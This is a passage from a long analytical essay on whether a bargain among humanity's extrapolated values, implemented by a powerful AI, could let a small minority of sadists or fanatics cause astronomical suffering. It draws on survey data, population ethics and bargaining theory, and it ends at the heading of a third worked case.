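A respondent who ticks a box also gives up nothing. In ordinary life, most people who agree that evil people should burn would do little to make it happen. Althaus and colleagues reply that a powerful AI could remove the practical steps between wanting something and getting it, since people would only have to say what they want. A value bargain would go further, because it would take people's preferences into account without requiring them to do anything.

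If nine in ten of the people who supported creating hell dropped the idea after an hour's thought, between 1 and 2.5 percent of the sample would still support it. That is at least as many as the 1 percent in Yudkowsky's calculation.

However, Yudkowsky's 1 percent want hell for everyone but themselves, while a participant could qualify in this survey by condemning one person in a hundred. Suppose 10 percent of people would each, as dictator, send 1 percent of humanity to hell and give everyone else heaven. If a lottery chooses the dictator, an average person has one chance in ten of getting a punisher and then one chance in a hundred of going to hell, or one in a thousand overall. The lottery would become worthless to that person only if hell were 999 times as bad as heaven is good. With Yudkowsky's punishers, the threshold was 99 times. So ten times as many punishers would pose about a tenth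 of the risk to the average person, because each would punish far fewer people.

One in a thousand is only an average, though. Punishers don't choose their victims at random, so members of a group that many people consider evil would face far worse odds and would have to concede the most. Some respondents also had more than 1 percent of humanity in mind. A quarter of everyone included in the analysis thought that at least 7 percent deserves unbearable pain forever.

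### The case that reflection removes cruelty

All these results are about what people want now, and some punitive wishes would clearly not survive extrapolation. A man who wants a minority punished because he believes it ruined his country would have no reason to want this once he learned that a drought was to blame. Many religious believers who said in the survey that we should create hell might, on reflection, find the idea blasphemous, because in Christianity and Islam judgement belongs to God. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans build a hell.

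Oliver Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) makes the most optimistic case, with a deliberately hard example. Habryka asks what Putin would do with the world if he had everything he wanted, faced no threat to his position, and could make himself wiser and learn any fact. He thinks the great majority of humans, including those we call bad, would choose a world full of happy and fulfilled beings. He doesn't believe that all minds converge on the same values as they get smarter, and he expects most animals and most AI systems to end up with quite alien values.

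Habryka argues that a dictator who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy them off, crush rivals and keep the public down, whatever he would personally prefer. Habryka doubts that such a man loves rigging elections or getting rid of disloyal generals, and thinks most of the reasons for cruelty would disappear if the dictator no longer needed to hold on to power. The contest for power also selects much more for competence than for malice, so Habryka expects a dictator to be worse than average but not a monster. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil.

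Hatred is harder to dismiss, and Habryka concedes that some people might use their power to torture their enemies forever. But he argues that they would not do it on a cosmic scale, which would leave the rest of the universe free for better things. Even someone with thousands of enemies has only thousands of people to torture. To fill galaxies with suffering, they would have to create trillions of copies of those enemies, which requires unusual views about what counts as hurting someone.

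Habryka also considered people who would create minds for some other purpose, such as to admire them or to lose battles against them. He compared these minds to cattle. The ideal cow for producing meat is a mass of muscle and fat with no awareness, and a mind built purely to admire someone would likewise probably lack whatever makes suffering possible. If it did suffer, a ruler who cared even slightly would have it redesigned.

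### Wishes that might survive

The commenters who disagreed with Habryka mostly accepted that false beliefs support a lot of cruelty, but doubted that the cruelty would always disappear with the beliefs. Thane Ruthenis gave the example of religious zealots who want people to burn in hell. Habryka thought few would keep the belief behind such a wish, because true beliefs are so useful that hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose false ones about something so important. Ruthenis answered that the wish might outlast the belief. A zealot may at first want sinners in hell because God wills it, then come to see hell as part of a just world. If he later learned that there is no God, he might conclude that someone else has to do the punishing. Another commenter added that a person whose extrapolated wishes govern the universe is close to being a god, and could make his old beliefs come true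 instead of giving them up.

It is unclear how often cruelty would persist if people gave up the beliefs behind it. Ruthenis suggested that deep cruelty is a normal part of being human. One fair objection was that a trait can be normal and still not survive reflection. Ruthenis then said that many people might endorse their cruelty even on reflection, but offered no evidence about how many.

Althaus and colleagues are pessimistic about fanatics in particular. A fanatic may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt, so extrapolating his wishes might only harden them. They imagine a theocrat in 2040 who has overseen thousands of executions. To correct his beliefs, an AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that aimed only to give him what he wanted might spare him this and change the world to suit his beliefs. They suggest designing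 an extrapolation procedure that presents evidence neutrally and offering it to fanatics as a chance to prove themselves right, but they admit that fanatics are skilled at absorbing contrary evidence without changing their minds.

One of Althaus and colleagues' own examples suggests that punitive preferences may not always survive reflection. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler. They cite the fantasy to show how deep the urge to punish goes, even in someone known for a compassionate view of human behaviour. But Sapolsky is adamant that he would never want to act on it, which they attribute to his knowledge of the causes of behaviour. In his case, that knowledge seems to have removed his endorsement of the impulse but not the impulse itself, as an optimist about extrapolation would predict.

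One commenter also disputed Habryka's claim that hatred stays small, describing an obsessive hater for whom no amount of Bob's pain is enough. Once Bob is suffering as much as one person can, making another Bob is the only thing left that feels to the hater like hurting him further. The hater doesn't need a theory of personal identity to want this. Habryka answered that this sounds like a compulsion the hater would be glad to lose on reflection. The commenter agreed that some haters would, but said others would notice that Bob would suffer less if they stopped hating him, and so would reflect only in ways that kept the hatred intact.

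How far a person can protect a value in this way depends on the extrapolation procedure. If the procedure supplies the facts first, the man who blames a minority for the drought learns the truth before he can protect his hatred. If it first gives him the power to edit his own mind, he may make the hatred permanent, so that learning the truth later doesn't change it. Yudkowsky's original proposal doesn't rule out the second order, because it lets people's wishes influence how the AI extrapolates them. An AI could run the extrapolation in many orders, but if the hatred survived in only some of them, the designers would still have to decide how much of this man's weight in the bargain should go to the version of him that hates.

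Another commenter said that people who enjoy cruelty might find endless beauty and variety in it and want as much of it as possible, just as others want a universe full of music. Habryka accepted that a liking for torture in general would be much more dangerous than hatred of particular people. He thought such a liking was extremely rare, blamed propaganda for the belief that it is common, and put the chance that Putin has it at about 3 percent.

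However, pleasure may be a less durable motive than principle. In the same discussion, a commenter distinguished things that people want only as long as they feel good, such as watching films, from things they want regardless, such as caring for their children. Enjoyment of power over others seemed to belong to the first group. Someone who tortures for fun might accept another kind of fun, and Althaus and colleagues think that most malevolent people would be fairly easy to buy off. They also observe that many people with sadistic or psychopathic traits wish they didn't have them, whereas fanatics are more likely to approve of their own desire to punish. If that is right, the wishes most likely to survive extrapolation are those held on principle, and people who punish on principle are a greater concern than people who hurt others for fun.

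### Why most people being benign is not enough

Habryka and his critics were arguing about what would happen if one particular person's values shaped the future. If 99 percent of people have benign reflective values, a future shaped by one person chosen at random has a 99 percent chance of being free of deliberate cruelty. But a value bargain includes everyone. The chance that a thousand people chosen at random would all be benign is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Among eight billion people, 80 million would not have benign values. Even if only one person in a million still wished for others to suffer after reflection, 8,000 such people would have delegates.

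If sadists were one in a million, they could make the others in the bargain give up everything only if hell were about a million times as bad as heaven is good. Suffering that bad may be more than a human mind can experience. But the sadists could still use their own share of the future's resources to create suffering.

Part of Habryka's case doesn't apply to a value bargain. He argued that fanatics whose minds are badly broken rarely rise to power, because a ruler has to be sane enough to do the job. But people don't have to be competent to be represented in a value bargain. A man who could never have run a village would have the same weight as a president, and a perfect delegate would negotiate for his extrapolated self.

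Habryka was also asking whether the harm would outweigh the good, which is a different question from whether there would be an s-risk. If the ruler tortures a thousand enemies forever and lets everyone else flourish, then after ten billion years his victims will have endured a combined ten trillion years of torture, probably more than all the years humans have lived so far. One commenter would prefer no future at all to a paradise in which a single person suffers like this for as long as physics allows. Habryka thinks that enough happy lives could make up for it, and that the real dispute is about how many. Both could agree that the claim "hatred doesn't scale" puts a much weaker limit on suffering when the victims never die.

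One advantage of including everyone is that the other parties to a bargain would object to terrible values, whereas a single ruler who held them would face no opposition. Althaus and colleagues expect that collective decisions would probably block the worst outcomes as long as fanatics remain a minority, though they warn that a fanatical bloc could still bargain for harmful concessions. They also say that fanatics tend to regard any compromise as a betrayal, which casts doubt on whether they would bargain. Punishers who refused every compromise would lose the vote in Cederborg's parliament, but if the lottery were real, their refusal would leave everyone to face it.

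## In what sense suffering is cheap

If one person in a million still wanted others to suffer after reflection, a bargain that divided resources by population would give this group only a millionth of them. According to the argument, that is still enough because suffering is "cheap". This may mean that a tiny share of cosmic resources could produce an enormous amount of suffering, or that the same resources can produce more intense pain than pleasure. It may also mean that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness, or that good things stop adding value beyond some point while bad things keep making the world worse. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and they lead to very different conclusions about a future that includes a few sadists.

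### A tiny share of an enormous total

Estimates of how many lives the resources in space could support usually come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom wanted to show how much good humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space, so he assumed these lives would be worth living, but the same resources could support miserable lives.

Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, at about 10<sup>13</sup>. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. One star could then run 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds at once and the whole supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>, which makes 10<sup>38</sup> human lives per century. For readers who doubt that a computer could be a person, he also supposed that an average star could sustain 10<sup>10</sup>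 biological humans, or 10<sup>23</sup> across the supercluster.

| Share of the supercluster | Simulated lives per century | Biological humans at one time |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| One in ten thousand | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| One in a million | 10<sup>32</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| One in a billion | 10<sup>29</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |

About 100 billion people have ever lived. A billionth of the supercluster could hold a thousand times that many at once, even if they all had biological bodies. If eight billion people divided its stars equally, each would get about 1,250 stars, with room for more than twelve trillion people.

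Only very large errors in Bostrom's inputs would change this conclusion. If simulating a brain took a million times as much computing as he assumed, a billionth of the supercluster could still run 10<sup>23</sup> lives per century. The supercluster is also a small part of what humanity might reach. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 10<sup>22</sup> stars. A billionth of those is as many stars as Bostrom counted in total, though he pointed out that the larger the region, the more likely it is that someone else reaches part of it first.

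Torturing 10<sup>14</sup> people would cause far more suffering than all humans have experienced so far. Daniel's test for an s-risk also counts the suffering of animals, which have greatly outnumbered humans, but the torture could continue for as long as the stars burned, so it might exceed that total too.

### When suffering outweighs everything else

These figures apply equally to happiness, since a billionth of the supercluster could also hold 10<sup>14</sup> delighted people. People who wish each other well would presumably control nearly all the rest. Whether the future as a whole would be bad depends on how bad the sadists' share is compared with how good everyone else's is.

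Suppose that a share *s* of all resources goes to suffering, and that each unit spent this way does *k* times as much harm as a unit of the rest does good. If the whole future would be worth 1 without any suffering, its value is

(1 − *s*) − *ks*.

This is negative when *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*).

| How many times as bad suffering is per unit (*k*) | Share at which the future becomes bad on balance |
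|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 100 | About 1% (1 in 101) |
| 1,000,000 | About 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,001) |

The number of stars doesn't appear in the formula. Doubling it would double both the happiness and the suffering, leaving the sign of the total unchanged. So in a large enough future, even a small share can produce vast suffering, but size alone can't make the future bad on balance. With *k* at 1, a sadist who controlled a thousandth of everything would lower the future's value from 1 to 0.998. With *k* at 100, the ratio Yudkowsky assumed for hell and heaven, the value would be about 0.9. With *k* at a million, it would be about −999.

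*k* is the product of two ratios: how much suffering a unit of resources produces relative to happiness, and how much a unit of suffering counts morally relative to a unit of happiness. If both ratios were ten, *k* would be 100.

### Whether pain is easier to produce than pleasure

Few people would accept an hour of the worst torture in return for an hour of the greatest pleasure they have known. Carl Shulman's 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* offers an evolutionary explanation. An animal loses all its later chances to reproduce when it dies but gains only one success when it mates, so natural selection would tend to make a deadly injury more painful than sex is pleasant.

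Someone who designed minds from scratch would not have to copy this imbalance. Shulman imagined hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and dolorium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible. He introduced both names, according to the EA Forum's entry *Hedonium*. He let H stand for the units of pleasure that hedonium would yield per joule of energy, and D for the units of pain that dolorium would yield per joule. "By symmetry," he wrote, "my default expectation would be that H=D." If so, a sadist with a thousandth of the energy could produce at most about a thousandth as much pain as everyone else could produce pleasure.

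Knutsson (2017) replied that nobody knows what these units are. He asked readers to imagine comparing the energy efficiency of fear and pride. It makes no sense to ask which takes more energy per unit until somebody defines a unit of each. One standard proposal uses the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that a subject can notice. Knutsson thought that building a machine to produce as many of these differences as possible might seem like cheating, because the machine could score extremely high without suffering especially severely.

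He also pointed out that efficiency differs from intensity. Matter that yields the most pleasure per joule might consist of a huge number of mildly contented minds, so H could equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. The difference matters for sadists who want a particular enemy to suffer as intensely as possible and don't care about the total. Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, and Knutsson noted that a machine for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to make than one for producing pleasure.

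The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* disputes the assumption of symmetry. The reply largely accepts Shulman's account of evolution. It is unconvinced that a big success, such as becoming a ruler with dozens of children, might matter more to reproduction than death does, because fathering that many children takes many separate events and a single death prevents them all. But it finds no argument in Shulman's essay for expecting symmetry once evolutionary pressures are removed. On an Epicurean view, for example, the greatest pleasure is the complete absence of pain, so pain could keep getting worse long after pleasure had reached its limit. The reply adds that people have no more experience of the worst possible suffering than of the greatest possible bliss, so their ignorance gives them no particular reason to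 expect the two to match.

The Center for Reducing Suffering also expects competition to keep suffering intense, since intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive and could help future minds survive too. That seems less likely if a single AI runs the future under a settled agreement, because minds would not have to compete to survive.

These objections show that the one-to-one ratio has little support, but they don't establish a better one. Someone who thinks a joule can produce a hundred times as much pain as pleasure would also need an argument.

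Even if Shulman is right, *k* could be large, because it depends on what people actually do with their resources, as well as what they could do. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than almost any others. Suppose hedonium is a thousand times as good per joule as ordinary happy lives, and dolorium is as bad as hedonium is good. If the sadists used their share to make dolorium while everyone else chose ordinary happy lives, *k* would be 1,000, and the sadists would need only about a thousandth of the resources to make the future bad on balance.

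Many sadists would not want dolorium, though. A man who wants heretics to suffer wants his victims to be recognisable people who know why he is punishing them. Such people would probably produce much less pain per joule than matter arranged only to produce pain.

### How much happiness people want in return

Even if somebody solved the problem of units and showed that a pain was exactly as intense as a pleasure, the pain might still count for more. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested whether people think so. They asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some happy and some unhappy, and to say what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not.

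In the first experiment, with 474 participants, the happy people always felt something like falling in love and the unhappy people something like torture. The second, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable, and varied how intense each side's experiences were. In the third, with 278 participants, the researchers described mild experiences and said that the good ones were exactly as intense as the bad ones, so that a typical person who had an hour of each would feel that the two hours together had been neutral.

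| What participants compared | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love and torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild experiences of exactly equal intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

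These answers imply that *k* is about 3, since someone who requires 76 percent of people to be happy will accept up to 24 percent unhappy. At that value, sadists would need nearly a quarter of the future's resources to make it bad on balance.

The ratio of 1.6 for equally intense experiences is the best evidence about moral weight, because in the other rows participants may have thought of the suffering as more intense. But 1.6 is an average. The most common answer in that experiment was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants answered 50 or 51, as people would if they gave happiness and suffering equal weight.

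Other questions gave very different results. Caviola and colleagues asked participants about adding one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. Participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. But in a pilot study, 172 people said how many happy people a new world would need for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create it. Their average answer was about 100, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. The article also describes a survey by Tomasik in which 99 people considered accepting one minute of extreme suffering in exchange for extra years of happy life. About 45 percent said no number of years would be enough.

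Part of the gap may exist because pressing a button makes the participant responsible for what happens. A person can think a world is good on balance and still refuse to create the victims in it. A value bargain is more like pressing the button than comparing existing worlds, since the parties would be authorising an AI to create whatever they agreed on.

The studies also may not measure a moral view at all. David Reinstein organised two expert evaluations of the research for The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of published work. According to his summary, one evaluator, Stijn Bruers, suspected that the wording affected the results. The researchers asked what percentage of people must be happy for a world to be positive, but not what percentage must be unhappy for it to be negative. If people would also require 62 percent to be unhappy before calling a world negative, they are treating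 happiness and suffering alike and regarding everything in between as roughly neutral.

The other evaluator, who was anonymous, objected to averaging answers from people who disagree. If half the participants said 51 percent and half said 99 percent, the average would be 75 percent, or three happy people for each unhappy one, which none of them believes. In a value bargain, each party would bring its own ratio, and those who said 99 percent would object to the sadist's plans much more strongly than those who said 51 percent.

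Philosophers who have thought about the question for years disagree just as widely. After weighing different moral theories, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve between four and ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If pain and pleasure are equally easy to produce, a future would then become bad once suffering took up between 9 and 20 percent of its resources. But *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) sets out an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can make up for it.

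The argument combines two premises that many people find plausible. The first is that some populations of terrible lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The second is that adding any number of good lives makes things worse if enough bad lives come with them. Enough slightly bad lives can therefore outweigh any number of good ones, and a large enough population of terrible lives is worse still. If so, no finite *k* is large enough for the deepest suffering, and the result depends on whether the sadists can create enough terrible lives. With a billionth of the supercluster, they could create at least 10<sup>14</sup>.

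### Limited goods and unlimited bads

The formula assumes that twice as much happiness is always twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice that makes many people doubt this. One option is a guaranteed utopia that never spreads beyond our solar system. The other is a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly perfect civilisation across the reachable universe and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction. If value grows in proportion to resources, the gamble is far better, because the reachable universe is vastly larger than the solar system. Someone might avoid that conclusion by holding that the value of goods has an upper limit, and that a utopia around a single star already achieves much of the value possible.

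The ranking of worlds then depends on whether we subtract the bads before or after applying the ceiling. Suppose that *x* units of goods are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), which never reaches 1, and that bads count in the same way with a minus sign. Compare a mixed world, containing 10 units of goods and 1 of bads, with a pure world, containing 5 units of goods and no bads. If we subtract first, the mixed world has 9 net units, worth 0.90, and beats the pure world, worth 0.83. If we value goods and bads separately and then add the results, the mixed world is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, well below the pure world's 0.83.

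Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count goods and bads separately, and they show how demanding this view is. Suppose that a utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the ceiling on value. If the floor is equally far away, one star's worth of bads gets at least halfway to it. A civilisation that devoted one of its 10<sup>22</sup> stars to bads and made the rest as good as possible would then lose about half of the value it could have had.

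But this future is still good on balance. As long as the floor is no further from zero than the ceiling, the bads can do little more than cancel the goods. A small share of suffering makes the future bad only if the floor is much further from zero than the ceiling, or if there is no floor. For example, suppose that the good stars are worth 1 in total and that each star devoted to bads subtracts 0.5, however many there are. Three bad stars out of 10<sup>22</sup> would then bring the total to −0.5. If eight billion people divided those stars equally, each person would get more than a trillion.

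Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that bads have a floor, because it seems possible to make any terrible future twice as bad by making it much larger. On a view with a floor, it could also be right to add almost unlimited suffering to a world already close to that floor in order to gain a little happiness. They conclude that counting goods and bads separately, with a ceiling but no floor, is perhaps the least implausible way to limit the value of goods. Derek Parfit, who founded modern population ethics, also held that "the badness of extra suffering never declines". He was drawn to the idea that extra happiness matters less and less, but finally rejected it because of its implications.

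Many people's intuitions seem to follow the same pattern. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilisations that differed only in size. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they cared less about the difference between one million and ten million, and on average they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation in every comparison, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Some participants may have worried about overpopulation, although the instructions ruled it out. Bostrom's supercluster would hold ten trillion times as many biological humans as the largest population in the experiment, so applying the pattern to the distant future requires a lot of extrapolation.

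A ceiling on goods has a practical effect only if it applies to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain very many alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is again roughly proportional to its resources. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a view that limits the value of humanity's difference can prefer one option even when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value for the universe as a whole. Without a floor on bads, such a view may also favour human extinction, since a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

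If someone unsure which view is right averages them, the view without a floor can dominate the result. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a person divides their confidence equally among three views. On all three, extinction has a value of 0 and the best possible future has a value of 1. The worst possible future has a value of −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third, which has no floor. Its average value is about −3,300, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would outweigh near-certainty of the best future. This result assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider another way of comparing the views, under which an option with a 10 percent chance of a terrible future comes out well ahead of a safe one.

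Forethought's companion essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that the prospects for trade between value systems depend on these same distinctions. They also determine how bad the bargain among a thousand people would be if the sadist received a thousandth of the resources. The future would be bad on balance only if *k* were more than 999, or if the value of goods had an upper limit and the badness of bads had no comparable limit. Otherwise the other 999 people could reasonably judge the agreement very good overall, even though it could lead to the torture of 10<sup>20</sup> people within the Virgo Supercluster alone.

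## What standard bargaining solutions guarantee

A bargain can give a small group much more or much less than its share of the population, depending on the rule for choosing among the deals that everyone would accept. In Yudkowsky's example, the majority would rather hand over the whole future than face the lottery, but it may not have to give up that much, just as someone willing to pay $300,000 for a house may get it for $250,000.

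In bargaining theory, a solution is a formula that selects one agreement from the possible outcomes, based on the parties' utilities and, in most versions, the disagreement point.

### Four ways to choose an agreement

The *Nash solution*, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, selects the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is its utility under the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point. Suppose two people must divide ten coins, value every coin equally and get nothing if they disagree. A split of nine and one gives a product of 9, seven and three gives 21, and five and five gives 25, so each person gets five coins.

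When parties have different bargaining weights, the weighted version raises each gain to the power of that party's weight before multiplying. For two parties, A and B, it maximises

(A's gain)<sup>A's weight</sup> × (B's gain)<sup>B's weight</sup>.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A would get eight of the ten coins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt chose this version so that a person's credence in each moral theory would affect the result. They also note that splitting a theory into identical copies and dividing its weight among them doesn't change the result. In a value bargain, fifty people with the same values and a weight of 0.001 each would therefore have the same effect as one party with a weight of 0.05.

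*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies how agents in distant parts of the universe might compromise, and lists a set of conditions that only the unweighted Nash solution satisfies. No party may end up worse off than it would be without a deal. No other available deal may make one party better off without making another worse off. Rescaling a party's utilities or swapping the parties' names must not affect who gets what. Removing an option the parties didn't choose must not change their choice. None of these conditions depends on what the parties want, so they apply to a bargain over torture in the same way as to one over money.

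Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed an alternative to Nash's solution based on different conditions. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* moves every party the same fraction of the way from the disagreement point to its ideal, the best result it could hope for, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Treutlein picks each party's ideal from all possible outcomes. Another version picks it only from outcomes that all parties would accept, which is more favourable to a sadist's victims. The calculations below use this second version unless otherwise noted.

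The *egalitarian solution* gives all parties equal gains, again as large as possible. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, specify that these gains must be in "interpersonally compared utilities". Applying the solution therefore requires someone to decide how much of one party's utility equals a unit of another's. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't require this comparison.

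The *weighted sum* also needs a common scale. It multiplies each party's utility by that party's weight, adds the results and selects the outcome with the highest total. What would happen if talks failed does not affect the selection.

The first three solutions guarantee only that no party ends up below its disagreement utility. The weighted sum doesn't guarantee even that. In one of Treutlein's examples, an available outcome leaves the first player 1 unit worse off than no deal would, and the second player 3 units better off. The sum favours this outcome because the total rises by 2.

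### Case A: a harmless project

Suppose 99 percent of people are ordinary, 1 percent are sadists, and a lottery chooses a dictator if they fail to agree. The AI can create a heaven, a hell, or something harmless that the sadists like, such as an enormous monument to themselves.

| Outcome | Ordinary parties | Sadists |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless project | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hell | −100 | 1 |

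If utility is proportional to resources, an ordinary party loses a tenth of heaven when a tenth of everything is spent on the project. The lottery is worth −0.01 to an ordinary party, as in Yudkowsky's calculation, and 0.01 to a sadist, who has a 1 percent chance of getting hell.

The sadists need at least 2 percent of the resources for their project, because anything less is worth under 0.01 to them. The ordinary parties would accept any share up to 100 percent, since even a universe entirely devoted to the monument is worth 0 to them, slightly better than the lottery. If *q* is the project's share, weighted Nash maximises

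(1.01 − *q*)<sup>0.99</sup> × (0.5*q* − 0.01)<sup>0.01</sup>.

The maximum is at *q* = 0.0299, so the sadists get about 3 percent of the resources. This is the 2 percent they need plus roughly one hundredth of what remains to bargain over.

Under weighted Nash, the majority gives up far less than it would be willing to, because it has 99 percent of the bargaining weight. Kalai-Smorodinsky, which has no weights, gives the project about 51 percent. With Treutlein's version of the ideal, the project gets about 68 percent, because the sadists' wish for hell raises their ideal even though nobody else would agree to hell.

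Treutlein dislikes that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores how many players want the same thing. Suppose three players divide a unit of surplus, and two of them have identical preferences, so whatever benefits one benefits the other. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, half the surplus goes to what the pair wants and half to what the third player wants, whereas under Nash the pair's share is two thirds. In a value bargain, the size of the majority affects the Kalai-Smorodinsky result only by changing the odds of the lottery.

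Weighted Nash doesn't depend on the scale of each party's utilities. If we multiplied all the ordinary parties' numbers by a thousand, making heaven worth 1,000 and hell −100,000, the project would still get 3 percent. Nobody can gain influence by claiming to feel everything a thousand times as strongly as others. Rescaling also doesn't change the ratio of hell's badness to heaven's goodness. That ratio reflects the gambles a person would take, and it determines how much the majority fears the lottery.

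| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | Largest share the majority would give the project | Share under weighted Nash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The project gets everything once hell is 9,801 (99 squared) times as bad as heaven is good. Being rare weakens the sadists by lowering both the chance of hell in the lottery and their weight in the talks. If one person in a million were a sadist, the majority would be willing to give up everything once hell was about a million times as bad as heaven is good, but weighted Nash would not make them do so until it was about a trillion times as bad. Anyone who expects very few sadists to survive extrapolation therefore has a reason to prefer weighted Nash.

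If we treat the numbers in the first table as directly comparable, the egalitarian solution gives the project 68 percent. Dividing all the sadists' utilities by ten, on the grounds that their satisfactions are trivial, raises the project's share to 96 percent, because the sadists then need many more resources to match the ordinary parties' gain. Multiplying their utilities by ten lowers the share to about 19 percent. Discounting the sadists' pleasure therefore makes them more influential when the solution equalises gains, although it would make them less influential under a weighted sum.

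### Case B: a lesser punishment

Now suppose the sadists don't want a monument or anything else harmless, but would settle for a lesser punishment. For an ordinary party, the lesser punishment is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and the maximum punishment is a million times as bad.

| Outcome | Ordinary parties | Sadists |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −100 | 0.6 |
| Maximum punishment | −1,000,000 | 1 |

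The lottery is worth 0.99 − 10,000 = −9,999.01 to an ordinary party but 0.01 to a sadist. The weighted Nash solution selects the lesser punishment with certainty, even though 99% of people want heaven and the punishment is 100 times as bad for them as heaven is good.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out when a theory with very little weight gets exactly what it wants from a choice between two options. Applied here, their condition compares the ratio of the two weights, 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101, with a product of two fractions. The first is what the majority loses by giving up heaven for the lesser punishment, divided by what it still gains over the lottery. The second is the sadists' gain over the lottery, divided by their gain over heaven. The product is

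(101/9,899.01) × (0.59/0.6) = 0.01003.

This is slightly smaller than 0.0101, so the sadists get what they want. A small change in the numbers wouldn't protect the majority. If the lesser punishment had a utility of −200 for ordinary parties, weighted Nash would impose it with a probability of 51 percent. At −1,000, the probability would be about 12 percent. In both cases, ordinary parties would have an expected utility of roughly −100.

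Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* discusses a guarantee called midpoint domination, which means that each party gets at least halfway from the disagreement point to its best result. In the simplest two-party problems, any solution that meets a few standard conditions, including equal treatment of the parties, provides this guarantee. The weighted Nash formula implies a similar one. Each party gets at least a fraction of the way, equal to its weight, from the disagreement point to the best deal for it that the others would accept.

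For the ordinary parties in Case B, that means at least 99 percent of the way from −9,999 to the best deal that the sadists would accept, which is worth about −0.7 to an ordinary party. That point is about −101, so the lesser punishment, at −100, satisfies the guarantee. Even a 99 percent guarantee provides little protection when the starting point is bad enough.

The other solutions that use the disagreement point do no better. Kalai-Smorodinsky imposes the lesser punishment with about 99.7 percent probability and otherwise gives everyone heaven. With Treutlein's version of the ideal point, it never gives anyone heaven and adds a 0.4 percent chance of the maximum punishment. The egalitarian solution is even worse if we take the numbers at face value. It combines a 99 percent chance of the lesser punishment with a 1 percent chance of the maximum, leaving ordinary parties with a utility of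 about −9,998.4. Both sides gain about 0.6 over the lottery, which barely helps the majority.

Treutlein observes that real groups needn't agree unanimously, because some members can leave and make a deal among themselves. Leaving wouldn't help the ordinary parties here, because they already agree with one another and would still face a 1 percent chance of a sadistic dictator.

If the sadists in Case B also valued a harmless project at 0.5, the weighted Nash solution would be to punish nobody and spend all the resources on that project. However, the parties can make this trade only if they bargain over punishment and resources together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much this can matter with the example of Jenny, who gives equal credence to two moral theories. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate to homeless people or to efforts to prevent extinction. If she treats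 the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, she can follow each theory on the choice that is more important according to that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this sensitivity against the Nash solution, since there is no obvious right way to divide up decisions. In a value bargain, a designer who separated punishment from the other issues for tidiness could remove the majority's only means of getting the sadists to give it up.

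### Case C: an empty universe as the fallback

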